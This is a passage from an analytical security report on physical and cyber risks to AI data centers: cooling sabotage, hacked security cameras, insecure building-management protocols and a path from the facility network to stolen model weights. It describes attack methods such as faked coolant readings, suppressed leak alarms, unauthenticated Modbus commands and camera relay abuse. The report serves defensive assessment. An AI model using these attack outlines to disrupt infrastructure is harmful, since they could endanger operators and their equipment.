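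Causing permanent chip damage would be harder than causing a shutdown, because the processor has its own temperature sensor and protection, which the cooling supplier does not normally control. Davis and Bizo say a pump failure could still damage chips, and Vertiv warns that memory and power regulators may have less protection than the processor. Vertiv also says 30 seconds is enough to damage a chip permanently, which seems to conflict with its statement that a shutdown saves the chip.

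An attacker with only software access might also be able to shorten the hardware's life by keeping the coolant a few degrees too warm, or by repeatedly heating and cooling it so that soldered joints expand and contract. The servers would keep working but might fail more often months later. To hide this, the attacker would have to make the coolant distribution unit report false temperatures, but the processors' own sensors would still show the extra heat. An operator who compares the two sets of readings could catch the attack early.

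Detecting a problem by waiting for failures to rise would be much harder. Davis and Bizo say liquid cooling should in theory make hardware more reliable by keeping its temperature steadier, but that this is largely unproven because data are limited. Without a reliable baseline failure rate, an operator might mistake a modest increase in failures for a bad batch of chips.

Water can destroy equipment that would survive overheating. Davis and Bizo expect a leak inside a server to cause short circuits almost immediately. The server usually has to be replaced, and the water may spill onto others in the rack. At the reference site, each of the roughly 670 racks of newer chips would account for almost $4 million of servers and networking. Staff may also have to shut down every computer on the same cooling loop while they repair the leak.

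Starting a leak usually takes physical access, for example to loosen a connector or install a weak hose. A manufacturer could also ship a defective part. Firmware could raise the pump pressure, but sound pipes and a mechanical relief valve should withstand that. An attacker could more realistically use software to suppress the alarm when an ordinary leak occurs. *ACS Cold Plate Leak Detection and Intervention*, from the Open Compute Project (an industry group that publishes hardware designs), treats leaks as rare but recommends that every site have ways to detect and stop them. A detector that does not depend on the coolant distribution unit would still work if someone had altered the unit's firmware.

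Some systems keep the coolant below atmospheric pressure, so a small hole draws air in rather than spraying water out. Others use a fluid that does not conduct electricity. Both designs reduce the risk of short circuits, but a large loss of coolant would still leave the chips without cooling.

Software might also wet the electronics without causing a leak. Water vapor condenses on any surface colder than the dew point, which is about 13°C in a room at 24°C and 50% humidity. If a controller lowered the coolant from 27°C to below 13°C, droplets could form on pipes and plates inside the servers. The chillers would have to supply water that cold, and many liquid-cooled sites use warmer water to save energy. A separate humidity and temperature alarm could warn staff before much water collected.

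Corrosion is slower. The wrong additives or incompatible metals can eat away at the plates, and loose particles can clog their narrow channels. Someone has to put the wrong fluid or material into the loop, but that could be a supplier or maintenance worker with authorized access. According to StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 flags four ways direct-to-chip cooling loops go wrong*, ASHRAE's data center committee recommends laboratory tests of the coolant after a loop has been filled under vacuum, to check that it is still evenly mixed. Regular sampling after that could reveal contamination while maintenance can still fix it.

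### Research on attacks that use heat

Most published research on "thermal attacks" concerns air-cooled data centers and predates the current generation of AI racks. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (Saridou, Bendiab and colleagues, 2021) surveys this research. In the usual attack, someone rents or takes over servers and runs workloads that produce as much heat as possible. The hot exhaust from those servers warms the air that neighboring servers draw in. If that air gets too hot, the neighboring servers may shut down to prevent damage.

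In their survey, Saridou and colleagues cite a study which found that an attack on 2% of a data center's servers could dramatically affect temperatures throughout the building. They do not give the data center's size, the amount of heat or the rise in temperature. The finding therefore shows that an attack can affect temperatures well beyond the servers it targets, but not that attacking 2% of servers would be enough to shut down any particular hall.

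These attacks work best where the operator has installed more servers than the power and cooling systems could support at full load. The operator assumes that the servers will never all be busy at once, and an attacker can make that assumption false. Another study in the survey showed that a customer of a shared data center could overload the cooling in this way. The attacker does not need to control a chiller or a pump, so banning Chinese cooling equipment would not prevent the attack.

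The survey also reports attempts to detect unusual heat. One system, tested on three months of data, predicted 18% of temperature anomalies an average of 12 minutes before they happened. A later method by the same researchers detected anomalies with 98% accuracy. But Saridou and colleagues say most detection methods cannot distinguish an attack from a legitimate job that produces a lot of heat.

Saridou and colleagues also write that reported incidents showed attackers could destroy thousands of servers by overheating them. They cite three works for this, but elsewhere in the survey they describe two of them as studies of possible attacks. They name no data center where this happened, so the statement is not good evidence of a real attack.

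These results may not carry over to liquid-cooled AI sites. Liquid carries most of the heat out of the room, so a hot server has less effect on the air its neighbors use, although racks on the same loop still share pumps and cold water. Training also runs thousands of chips near full power, which leaves an attacker less heat to add. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on attacking liquid-cooled AI racks. The newer research covers accidental failures and control methods, which help estimate the damage but do not show how an attacker would get in.

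### The CME outage and other accidents

On November 28, 2025, a cooling failure at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on markets run by CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. The outage lasted more than 10 hours and affected contracts for gold, oil and interest rates, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CyrusOne, which owns the data center, said the building never lost power.

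CyrusOne blamed workers who had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose. CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it, because its information suggested that the outage would be short. An attacker could exploit this decision more easily than any other part of the accident. False readings that made the cooling appear to be recovering could persuade an operator to wait, even if the attacker had no way to damage a chiller.

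The outage affected CyrusOne as well as the exchange. Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne, and Citigroup analysts pointed out that data center leases can let customers leave over cooling problems. CyrusOne later installed more backup cooling at the site, according to Reuters' *Data center operator CyrusOne adds more cooling after outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2025).

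A power fault can shut down cooling, as happened at Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research center. After an inverter in one UPS failed, all the chillers and water pumps stopped, and the data center overheated. Staff began switching off computers to reduce the heat. In its early account, the laboratory could not explain why all the chillers and pumps had stopped when it had three sets.

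Cooling failures have also affected cloud companies. In May 2026, overheating at an Amazon data center in Virginia disrupted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for more than five hours. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reported that Amazon had not yet said how the overheating began. CoreWeave had two cooling problems at the same site within a week in November 2026. During the first, it switched off some computers to reduce heat, according to *CoreWeave* (2026) on outages.live, a website that copies companies' status notices. The problem took almost 18 hours to resolve. The second affected liquid-cooled servers in one hall, and CoreWeave gave no cause in its first notice.

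The thermal-attack survey, the engineering guidance and the accounts of these outages contain no documented case of tampering with Chinese-made cooling equipment at a data center. That does not rule out tampering, because operators often publish little about the cause of a failure. As with a battery fire, an investigator would need the command history and a copy of the controller's firmware made before anyone reset or replaced the controller.

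## Security cameras

An attacker who hacks a security camera can see inside the data center and, because a camera is also a small computer, may be able to reach other devices on the same network. The camera itself can't cut the building's power or stop its coolant. Chinese-made cameras have a long record of serious security flaws, which criminals and government hackers have exploited. None of the published cases proves that a manufacturer added a flaw on purpose, and no one seems to have counted the Chinese cameras in data centers.

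### Inside a networked camera

A security camera's sensor turns light into data, and its processor compresses the data into video. The processor also runs the camera's firmware, which usually includes a small web server that lets staff watch the video or change the settings from a browser.

Many large sites send the video to a recorder in the building. Other customers pay a company to store it in the cloud, and they watch it through a website. Some manufacturers also run a relay, a server that lets owners watch from a phone while the recordings stay on site. The camera opens a connection to the relay, which passes the phone's requests to the camera over that connection. Firewalls often allow this because the connection starts inside the building.

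Chinese-made cameras typically lack encryption and contact their manufacturer by default, according to a Department of Homeland Security bulletin described in ABC News' *Internet-connected cameras made in China may be used to spy*. Because of this default contact, traffic to a server in China is weak evidence of spying. In the bulletin's most specific case, cameras at a US oil and gas firm communicated in March 2024 with servers in China, one of them "possibly associated" with a state-sponsored hacker. ABC News does not report what the cameras sent.

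The amount of data a camera sends can be a better clue to whether it is leaking images. A camera that streams video at 4 megabits per second sends about 43 gigabytes a day. One that sends a 200-kilobyte still picture every minute sends 0.29 gigabytes a day. An operator that measures outgoing traffic would probably notice the stream but might miss the pictures, even though they could be enough to follow a guard's rounds.

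A camera can endanger the network wherever it is pointed. DHS warned that an attacker could use a camera to reach other devices and steal data, or to suppress alarms if the camera shared a network with safety systems. In a laboratory test, researchers at the security company OPSWAT took full control of two TP-Link home cameras and said an attacker could use them against other devices on the same network. They had no evidence of attacks on real owners, according to Cybernews' *TP-Link Tapo camera flaw lets hackers seize full control*. In a data center, an intruder's reach would depend on how well the operator separates the cameras from other equipment.

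### What an intruder could learn from the video

Indian security officials have warned that camera footage can reveal a building's layout and entrances, people's routines and the contents of computer screens, according to The Free Press Journal's *Intelligence Agencies Flag Security Risks In ‘Made In India’ CCTV Cameras* (2026). Cameras in a data center could capture similar information.

| Camera location | What an attacker could learn | Main limit |
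|---|---|---|
| Fence, gate, loading dock | Guard rounds, shift changes, delivery companies | Someone outside could see much of this anyway |
| Door with a keypad or card reader | Door codes, badge designs, who has access | A code is not enough if the door also checks a fingerprint |
| Electrical and cooling rooms | Layout, makes and models, position of manual switches | Small labels may be unreadable |
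| Control room | Alarm screens, written passwords, how staff respond to faults | Depends on the camera's angle |
| Server hall | Number and type of racks, arrival of new hardware | Does not show what the computers are working on |

Whether a label is readable on camera depends on the camera's resolution and the width of the scene it covers. A camera with 3,840 pixels across an 8-meter-wide scene has 480 pixels per meter. At that resolution, a brand name in letters 3 centimeters tall is about 14 pixels high and usually readable, but a serial number in 5-millimeter letters is only 2.4 pixels high and unreadable. The same camera placed close to a door might cover only 2 meters, so a keypad button 1 centimeter wide would span 19 pixels, and a viewer could probably see which buttons someone pressed.

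Video from the cameras would mainly help someone plan an intrusion, since it contains none of the data on the servers. An attacker could use a model number to look up known flaws, and a guard's timetable to work out when a room is likely to be empty. An attacker who controlled the cameras could also switch them off during a break-in, or watch whether staff had found the cause after sabotaging the cooling.

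The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East suggest that governments find hacked cameras useful. PetaPixel's *Campaigners Urge Chinese-Made Cameras Be Removed From UK Sites* (2026) reports a claim by a Ukrainian campaigner, Oleksii Kuprienko, about footage from a camera believed to be Hikvision's. He said it showed an air defense system at work in early 2024 and that the position "was struck" shortly afterwards. This does not prove that the footage guided the strike. Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign* cites reports that Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras for years to watch Iran's leaders. Israel could do this without having made the cameras.

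A spy who only wants to see the outside of a site can install a camera nearby instead of hacking one. In April 2026, Delhi police arrested 11 people over an alleged spy network that had installed nine solar-powered cameras with SIM cards near Indian military sites. Hacking a data center's cameras is therefore mainly useful for seeing inside.

### The 2021 Hikvision flaw

The world's two largest makers of security cameras, Hikvision and Dahua, are both Chinese. Watchful IP (2021), a pseudonymous security researcher, described the best-documented flaw in Hikvision's cameras in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution (RCE) vulnerability in Hikvision IP camera/NVR firmware (CVE-2021-36260)*. The researcher reported that anyone who could reach a camera's web server could take complete control of it without a password. The attacker would have more control than the owner, whom Hikvision limits to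 a small set of commands, and the camera's logs would not show the attack. The flaw affected most of Hikvision's recent product ranges and some firmware from as early as 2016.

Hikvision's *Security Notification* (2021) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. In *RCE Vulnerability in Hikvision Cameras (CVE-2021-36260)* (2021), the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged owners to install the new firmware.

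Hikvision confirmed the flaw about two hours after receiving the full report on June 23, 2021, and announced it on September 18. Watchful IP thought this was quick for such a large range of products. But when he published his findings, corrected firmware was still missing from some of Hikvision's regional download sites.

Many owners did not install the fix. Almost a year later, the security company CYFIRMA found more than 80,000 cameras still vulnerable (Paganini, 2022). The Record's *Experts warn of widespread exploitation involving Hikvision cameras* describes criminal and government hackers targeting the flaw. According to an FBI notice, one hacking group scanned cameras in the US and four allied countries for this and several other weaknesses in March 2024.

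Attackers are still targeting Hikvision devices. The security company GreyNoise recorded attempts in Ukraine between September 23 and October 1, 2026. The attackers sent only a test command, according to *Хтось масово зламує вебкамери в Україні*, a news report from the Ukrainian site 24tv.ua. GreyNoise could not say whether they had taken over any cameras or whether the attempts were connected to Russian missile strikes at the time.

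Cybernews also cites a count of more than 67 million attempted attacks on Hikvision cameras across UK networks in 2025. A single automated scanner can make thousands of attempts, so the count is a poor measure of how many cameras attackers compromised.

### Dahua and the manufacturer's relay

Two flaws in Dahua cameras, also disclosed in 2021, let an attacker log in without a valid password. Dahua released fixes, but an attacker was still exploiting the flaws in 2026. *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, describes how one operator took over more than 14,530 Dahua devices in 35 days that summer, mostly in Ukraine and Russia. Hunt.io learned the details because the operator had accidentally left the campaign's files open to the internet.

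The operator got into about 85% of the devices, 12,324 in all, by guessing passwords. It used the two old flaws to get into another 1,923. On these, it added a hidden account that survives a password change and, on most firmware, a factory reset. The intruder could therefore still have access after the owner installed the update.

Attackers compromised only 283 devices through Dahua's relay, but this route matters most for assessing risk that comes from the vendor. The relay can find a camera behind a firewall from its serial number alone. Cybernews' *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras* reports that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, warned that these numbers follow a predictable pattern, so attackers can guess them.

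It is less clear how much access the serial number gives an attacker. According to a note in the operator's code, 89.4% of active serial numbers required no login. Hunt.io treats this as access to the camera, but CERT-UA describes a further step in which the attacker guesses a weak password or exploits a flaw. SC Media's *Operation CameraSwarm compromises over 14,500 Dahua devices* also places the relay connection before the camera's own password check. The 89.4% may therefore be the share of cameras the operator could contact, rather than the share whose video it could watch.

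SC Media reports that the operator was probably a Russian speaker, and none of these accounts suggests that Dahua or the Chinese government took part. Dahua reviewed parts of Hunt.io's research before publication. If an outsider could misuse the relay, Dahua could presumably do so more easily, as could a government that gave Dahua orders. A camera that cannot connect to the internet is not exposed to this risk.

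Researchers have kept finding other flaws. In 2025, the security company Bitdefender disclosed two critical ones after Dahua issued fixes, according to TechRadar's *Hackers could take over millions of Dahua CCTV cameras*. In a June 2026 advisory, Dahua thanked outside researchers for finding at least three more.

### Programming error or back door?

In *Request for Comment response (CVE-2021-36260)*, Watchful IP (2021) answered "No, definitely NOT" to the question of whether the Chinese government had ordered the 2021 Hikvision flaw. He pointed out that some of Hikvision's firmware did not have the flaw, and said that a deliberate back door would look completely different. He also said that Hikvision had not influenced his wording.

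He had taken the firmware apart, so his opinion deserves more weight than a guess based on the brand. But he withheld the technical details others would need to check it, to protect owners who had not updated. His argument also applies less well to a skilled spy agency, which might disguise a back door as an ordinary mistake.

In 2017, another researcher called an earlier Hikvision flaw a "backdoor". The flaw let anyone impersonate any user of a camera. Karas (2017), in *Hikvision Backdoor Exploit*, agreed with the term and accused Hikvision of misleading its dealers about how serious the flaw was. Calling the flaw a backdoor describes the access it allowed but doesn't show who put it there or why.

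Hikvision has also disputed the importance of some findings. When Lithuania's national cybersecurity center reported vulnerabilities in a Hikvision camera in 2021, the company told the trade publication IPVM that they were in other companies' software and that the center had not shown anyone could exploit them. Flaws in another company's software can still be dangerous.

Dahua's *Security Advisory* (2025) argues more generally in the company's defense that cybersecurity problems affect connected devices "regardless of their origin". This is true of programming errors, but it does not address the concern about orders from Beijing.

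### The breach at Verkada

Verkada, a California company, stores its customers' video in its own cloud service. In March 2021, hackers said they had accessed live feeds from 150,000 of its cameras in hospitals, prisons, schools, police departments and companies. Turton (2021), in *Security cam hack reveals inner workings of hospitals, police departments and companies*, named the carmaker Tesla and the internet company Cloudflare among the victims.

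Security Systems News reports that the hackers accessed footage from 97 of about 6,000 customers, or 1.6%, and viewed only some of the cameras available to them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later accused Verkada of failing to require strong passwords, encrypt customer data adequately or secure its network. The customer data Verkada collected included site floorplans, so an intruder who obtained it would not need to work out a building's layout from video.

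Verkada's service connected all the cameras, so the hackers did not have to break into them one at a time. For a data center, an American camera that stores video in a poorly protected cloud could be riskier than a Chinese one whose video never leaves the building. American brands can also have flaws in the camera itself. In February 2026, CISA warned of a flaw in several Honeywell models, also rated 9.8, that could let an attacker watch the video without logging in, according to TechRadar's *Honeywell CCTV cameras vulnerable to hijacking which allows hackers to crack passwords*.

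### Chinese cameras under other names

An owner may not know who made a camera, because companies often buy finished cameras and sell them under their own brand. This practice, called white-labeling, is usually legal, but some sellers lie about it. In 2019, US prosecutors charged Aventura Technologies, a US company, with selling Chinese security equipment as its own. The Treasury Department learned from the investigation that some of this equipment was in its buildings, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

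Searching by brand can miss much of the related equipment. According to GAO, the Pentagon found just over 300 cameras and recorders on its network in 2019 from the five Chinese companies named in a federal purchasing ban, including Hikvision and Dahua. When it added their affiliates and other brands that had admitted selling restricted products, the total was about 1,500, roughly five times as many.

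Flaws also spread through relabeled products. In JVN's *Information from SAXA, Inc* (2024), the Japanese company SAXA confirmed that some of its products had vulnerabilities found in Dahua's. SAXA said an attack could crash or reset a device but not leak its video. Operation CameraSwarm also involved devices from several other brands that use Dahua's communication method.

Chinese processors make a camera's origin even harder to establish. In November 2026, Indian officials warned that some cameras sold as "Made in India" contained Chinese processors and firmware. The officials spoke anonymously, and The Free Press Journal's account names no brands. Chip companies often supply basic software with their chips, so brands that use the same processor can have the same flaw. Using a company's processor does not by itself give that company access to the camera.

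### How many are in data centers

In a bulletin reported by ABC News, DHS estimated that about 12,000 Chinese-made cameras were in use at hundreds of US critical infrastructure organizations in early 2024. ABC News also cites the bulletin as saying there were "tens of thousands" on such organizations' networks, without explaining the difference. DHS thought the number had grown by as much as 40% in a year despite a federal import ban, probably because of white-labeling (selling the cameras under other brands). Neither ABC News nor GAO gives a figure for data centers.

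The banned brands may be rarer at large US data centers than elsewhere, because companies that want government customers have a reason to avoid them. Relabeled cameras could still be common, and a network scan may not find them. A Pentagon scan in December 2025 found only three restricted devices, but it covered only the edge of the network, and GAO had not asked agencies to look for the companies' affiliates. Network scans also miss cameras on separate networks. The Pentagon's 2019 inventory found more than 1,000 such cameras from the five companies, often because staff checked in person.

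## Building-management systems and the facility network

An attacker who takes over a data center's building-management system can send commands to cooling, power and door equipment from many manufacturers at once. The best-known systems come from American, Canadian and European brands, so the risk from Chinese vendors lies mostly in the controllers, gateways and sensors connected to them. Contractors' remote access is a weakness whatever the brand. Stealing an AI model through the building-management system would be much harder than disrupting the building, because the attacker would first have to get from the facility network to the servers.

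### From sensors to the console

Sensors measure conditions such as temperature and water pressure, while valve motors and switches change them. A controller, a small computer, reads nearby sensors and runs a program that adjusts the valves and switches. A supervisory server exchanges readings and settings with all the controllers, and operators use it through an on-screen console.

Devices from different manufacturers often use different protocols (rules for formatting messages), so gateways translate between them. Many large sites also use data-center management software to track both the building and the computers.

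| Layer | Example | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, motors and switches | Coolant thermometer, valve motor | Report a false temperature or move one valve |
| Controller | Computer that runs a group of pumps | Misuse the equipment wired to it |
| Gateway | Translator between a chiller and the console | Change or block messages in both directions |
| Supervisory server and console | Control-room system | Command much of the building and change what operators see |
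| Data-center management software | Program that tracks racks, power and cooling | Possibly command servers as well as building equipment |

Controllers usually keep running their own programs if the supervisory server fails. Switching the server off would therefore leave operators unable to monitor the building's systems, but the cooling might continue normally. To cause an outage, an attacker would have to use the server to send the controllers harmful settings.

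### Why controllers accept commands from anyone

Two of the most common protocols are Modbus, from the late 1970s, and BACnet, which became a standard in 1995. According to *An Invisible Attack Surface*, a 2026 study by the security company TrendAI, the designers of such protocols assumed that everything on the network could be trusted.

A basic Modbus command contains a device address, a code for the action, the memory location to change and the new value. If that location holds the coolant's target temperature, the command changes the coolant's temperature. On older wiring, the message ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message and used to detect transmission errors. Anyone can calculate a correct checksum, so it does not prove who sent the command.

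Basic BACnet has the same weakness. Many BACnet devices also reveal their name, firmware version and a list of the equipment they control in response to any request. TrendAI found devices online that revealed room names such as "Server Room 3-East."

This openness mattered less when controllers were wired only to each other. *(in)security in building automation* (2017), a Black Hat security conference paper, warns that newer versions of BACnet and KNX, a protocol common in Europe, are much easier to attack because they run over ordinary computer networks. Modbus can now run over these networks too, and attackers have exploited this. TrendAI cites malware called FrostyGoop, which used Modbus commands to disrupt heating in 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, during freezing weather.

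Secure versions of BACnet and Modbus can verify the sender and encrypt messages, but many older controllers do not support them. Claroty, which sells security for industrial equipment, surveyed more than 750,000 devices at large data centers for its July 2026 report, *State of CPS Security*. It found that 88% of building-management devices and 86% of UPS units used insecure protocols. These figures do not show how many of these devices an attacker could reach.

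### What the console adds

An attacker who takes over the console can get around precautions that work against a single bad supplier. The reference site's owner might buy its 75 or so coolant distribution units from three manufacturers, so that no single harmful update could stop them all. But if one console controls all three brands, the attacker could use it to stop every unit with ordinary commands, without altering any firmware.

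An attacker could also hide the result by making the console show normal temperatures while the coolant warms up. Operators at a large site rely on the screen because they cannot watch every pump in person. VPN Central's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* reports that US agencies have seen attackers alter the data on operators' displays. The attackers had been targeting industrial controllers from the US company Rockwell Automation since at least March 2026.

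According to TrendAI, a flaw in some Rockwell controllers lets an attacker change the program running on the controller while the engineer's computer still displays the original. TrendAI found 87 controllers of the affected type connected to the internet.

An attacker who took over the console would still not control the processors' own temperature protection or any hardwired protection. The attacker could therefore cause an outage and delay its diagnosis more easily than destroy hardware.

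In some data centers, an attacker could cause an outage by faking temperature readings, without tampering with the cooling system. Saridou and colleagues describe sites where networked sensors measure the temperature of the air entering the servers, and servers or whole racks must shut down if it gets too hot. Where that shutdown is automatic, a false reading could turn off servers that are not overheating.

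### The 2021 lockout in Germany

Attackers who take over a building's controllers can lock out its operators. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) describes an attack on an office building in Germany in which an engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers. The attackers entered through a connection left open to the internet, erased three-quarters of the devices in the building's system and locked them with a password. For several weeks, staff had to turn the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers.

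The password was a KNX security feature meant to stop outsiders from changing a device. It is four bytes long, which allows

2<sup>32</sup> ≈ 4.3 billion combinations.

Trying every possible password at 100 guesses a second would take about 16 months. Limes Security, the company that investigated, estimated more than a year because the devices respond slowly. Its researchers instead searched the memory of a device whose processor was unprotected and found the password in 45 minutes.

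The same password worked on devices from several manufacturers, so using different brands did not protect the building. The attackers could have made recovery much harder by giving each device its own password. CISA warns that owners often cannot reset this kind of password without knowing the current one.

Nobody knows who carried out the attack or why. The devices kept no logs, and the attackers left no ransom demand. A second European firm then reported a similar lockout, and it believed the attackers had got in through a temporary gateway that builders had forgotten to remove. A data center built in a hurry could easily have a forgotten gateway too. If the data center used KNX only for lighting, a lockout would be mostly an inconvenience, but a lockout of cooling controllers could keep the site offline until staff replaced them or ran the cooling equipment by hand.

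### How exposed data centers are

Claroty found that fewer than 1% of the power, cooling and other infrastructure devices in its survey were directly exposed to the internet. A further 18% were "one hop" away, meaning they communicated with a system that made risky connections to the internet. That share was 41% for power distribution units (which feed electricity to the racks), 33% for cooling systems and 14% for building-management systems.

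A device one hop away is not necessarily open to attack, because an attacker would have to take over the system in between and be able to send commands from it. Claroty sells products that find these connections, so it has a reason to stress them, but the survey does show that lacking a direct internet connection is weak evidence that a device is isolated.

Claroty's figures for known flaws can seem contradictory. In the 2026 survey, about 1.2% of building-management devices had a flaw that attackers were known to have exploited somewhere. Yet Claroty (2025) found such flaws in the building-management systems of 75% of organizations, in a survey that included hospitals, shops and factories as well as data centers. The two results are compatible because one flawed device is enough to put an organization in the 75%. If each device had a 1.2% chance of having such a flaw, an organization with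 100 devices would have at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.988<sup>100</sup> ≈ 70%.

In the 2026 survey, 40% of the building-management devices ran outdated firmware, far more than had known exploited flaws. Updating a controller may require planned downtime, so operators tend to put it off.

TrendAI's headline result is more alarming than its evidence supports. The company searched for internet-connected control devices within a kilometer of 1,063 US data centers and found 6,300. But it estimated their locations from internet addresses, which providers often register to a point near a city center. As a result, 92% of the devices shared 15 sets of coordinates. TrendAI's breakdown shows exposed devices near only 100 of the data centers, and many of these devices could be in ordinary offices.

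The same problem affects TrendAI's finding that 13.1% of data centers permitted since 2021 had exposed devices nearby, compared with 4.9% of those from before 2010. Rushed construction could explain the difference, but so could where companies have been building. The 16 exposed devices from Vertiv and its Liebert brand are better evidence of a problem inside data centers, because Vertiv specializes in data center power and cooling.

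### Flaws in power and building controls

Researchers have found serious flaws in the products that manage this equipment. *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers*, published in 2023 by the security company Trellix, describes four in CyberPower's PowerPanel Enterprise, which manages a site's power equipment from one place. It describes another five in Dataprobe's iBoot, a power distribution unit that lets staff switch equipment on and off remotely.

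Both products had built-in passwords and flaws that let an attacker bypass the login. An attacker could combine flaws to take full control, cut power to connected equipment and perhaps reach other systems on the network. The worst of the iBoot flaws had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

More than 750 iBoot units were reachable over the internet in 2021, but customers also use them for digital signs and telephone equipment, so this is not a count of data center devices. Both manufacturers released fixes, and Trellix knew of no attacks that had used the flaws.

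Claroty later found flaws in two products closer to the core of a large data center. One was a Trane heating and cooling controller that an attacker could take over without logging in. The other was a network card for Vertiv UPS units. Facilities Dive quotes the researchers' warning that an attacker could use the card to send an "output OFF" command, which cuts power to everything the UPS supplies. TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption, create safety hazards* says hackers are targeting such equipment, but it describes no actual attack. Trane and Vertiv had fixed the flaws before Claroty published them.

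Building-management consoles also have security flaws. Automated Logic's WebCTRL, a widely used one, sent sensitive information without encryption, according to BeyondMachines' *Multiple flaws reported in Automated Logic WebCTRL Premium Server*. Another flaw let someone with access to the computer running WebCTRL impersonate its service and send malicious messages to other devices.

A vulnerability record from GCVE (2026) describes a flaw in Schneider Electric's building-management software that could let a malicious graphics file run code. Consoles use graphics files to display plans of the building and its equipment, so a contractor could deliver the attack in a new drawing. The record lists no known exploitation.

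### Who makes these systems

None of the companies whose products have these flaws is Chinese. TrendAI's scan roughly shows which brands are most common in the US, although it counts devices exposed to the internet rather than sales.

| Brand | Home country of the brand | Exposed devices |
|---|---|---|
| Niagara (Tridium, owned by Honeywell) | US | 1,785 |
| Automated Logic and Carrier | US | 247 |
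| Delta Controls | Canada | 237 |
| Trane | US | 102 |
| Distech Controls | Canada | 101 |
| Schneider Electric | France | 28 |
| Vertiv and Liebert | US | 16 |

These brands account for 2,516 devices, or 40% of the 6,300. The list leaves out most of the others, and TrendAI searched for several brands by name, which would have raised their totals. A company that protects its products well would also appear less often than its sales suggest. The scan still supports the view that Western brands dominate in the US, but it provides no evidence about data centers elsewhere.

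The brand on the console also does not show who made the equipment connected to it. Niagara's main selling point is that it brings equipment from many manufacturers together on one screen, and some of that equipment may be Chinese.

The risk a part poses depends more on its position on the network than on its price. A simple thermometer whose electrical resistance changes with temperature has no firmware and cannot send commands. A networked humidity sensor is a small computer, and malicious firmware could make it send commands to pump controllers on the same network. Basic BACnet and Modbus do not verify who sent a command, so a cheap Chinese sensor could in principle stop an American pump.

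A gateway is more dangerous because it carries messages in both directions. Malicious firmware could stop a pump and report to the console that the pump was still running. Ordinary flaws can give outsiders similar control. DataCenterNews' *Claroty finds flaws in EnOcean SmartServer IoT platform* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers run commands on a building-automation gateway from EnOcean, a German company.

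Claroty's 2026 survey found that 23% of a group of smart devices, which included environmental sensors and gateways, had flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The survey does not list the devices' manufacturers, so it cannot show whether Chinese devices were worse. None of the attacks or flaws described here involved a Chinese manufacturer using a sensor or gateway against a customer.

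### Contractors' remote access

The companies that install and repair facility equipment often want to connect to it remotely. TrendAI says the easiest way to allow this is to let connections from the internet pass straight through to the device, instead of requiring an encrypted connection and a separate login. Contractors may also install mobile modems, which bypass the site's firewall as a hidden radio would.

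In July 2026, CISA warned that modems installed by operators, vendors or contractors may be missing from a site's records and routine security scans, according to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). The warning followed attacks on US water systems in which intruders changed controllers' passwords and network addresses. Some utilities had to run their equipment by hand and tell customers to boil their water.

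Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices, counts about 134,000 systems worldwide with exposed industrial controls. About 70% are on consumer or mobile networks, where the registered address often identifies the phone company but not the owner. A researcher who finds an exposed controller may therefore be unable to warn the people who run it.

An attacker who breaches a supplier that monitors equipment at many sites could gain access to all of them. Claroty cites a report that Killnet, a Russian hacking group, attacked Alpha Technologies, a supplier of backup power, in April 2026. The group claimed access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks, though being able to see a UPS doesn't necessarily mean being able to switch it off. If the claim is even partly true, a hostile government could misuse a supplier's connections without owning the supplier.

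The best-known breach through a building contractor happened in 2013 at Target, the US retailer, and exposed 40 million payment cards. The attackers got in with a login stolen from a heating and cooling contractor. People often cite the case as an example of hacking through air conditioning, but it isn't evidence of flaws in cooling equipment, only of the risk from contractors' credentials.

### From the facility network to model weights

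An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Pumps, chillers and building controllers have no need to store or process weights. To steal them through the facility network, an attacker would have to:

1. take over a device or console on that network;
2. find a connection from there to the servers' network;
3. obtain a login or exploit a flaw at the other end;
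4. reach a server that holds the weights in a usable form;
5. copy the weights out of the building without anyone stopping the transfer.

The attacks and product flaws described above mostly concern the first step. Trellix warns that a power-management product could give attackers a way into the wider network, but its report describes no theft of AI weights.

The management port found on most servers may connect them to the facility network. Behind the port is a small separate processor that can restart the server or change its firmware even when the main processor is off. Censys' *Who's Knocking on Your PLC?* says IPMI, a protocol used for these ports, is often found near industrial control networks. Operators may want such a link so they can shut servers down before they overheat. An attacker who could use this link might switch the servers off, and one with full administrator rights might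 be able to install software that gives access to the weights.

Shared management software may also connect facility equipment to the computers. In the self-published proposal *Cognitive Infrastructure*, Sunkara (2025) argues for managing power, cooling, networks and computers through one interface, because separate tools slow decisions down. CoreWeave's rack-management software already handles power, cooling and firmware updates together. An attacker who takes over a combined system may already have permission to change both a pump and a server.

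Staff can also connect the networks by accident. An engineer might use one laptop on both networks, or the same password for the building console and the servers. A contractor might have an account that can log in to both systems.

If the two networks have no physical connection and share no computers or accounts, a remote attacker cannot get past the second step. Many sites instead run both networks on the same equipment and use software settings to separate the traffic. This can work well, but it depends on those settings and on every computer allowed to communicate with both networks.

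An attacker might also use the building-management system to unlock doors for an accomplice. That would not require a network connection, but the accomplice would have to enter the building and then get past the servers' own protections.

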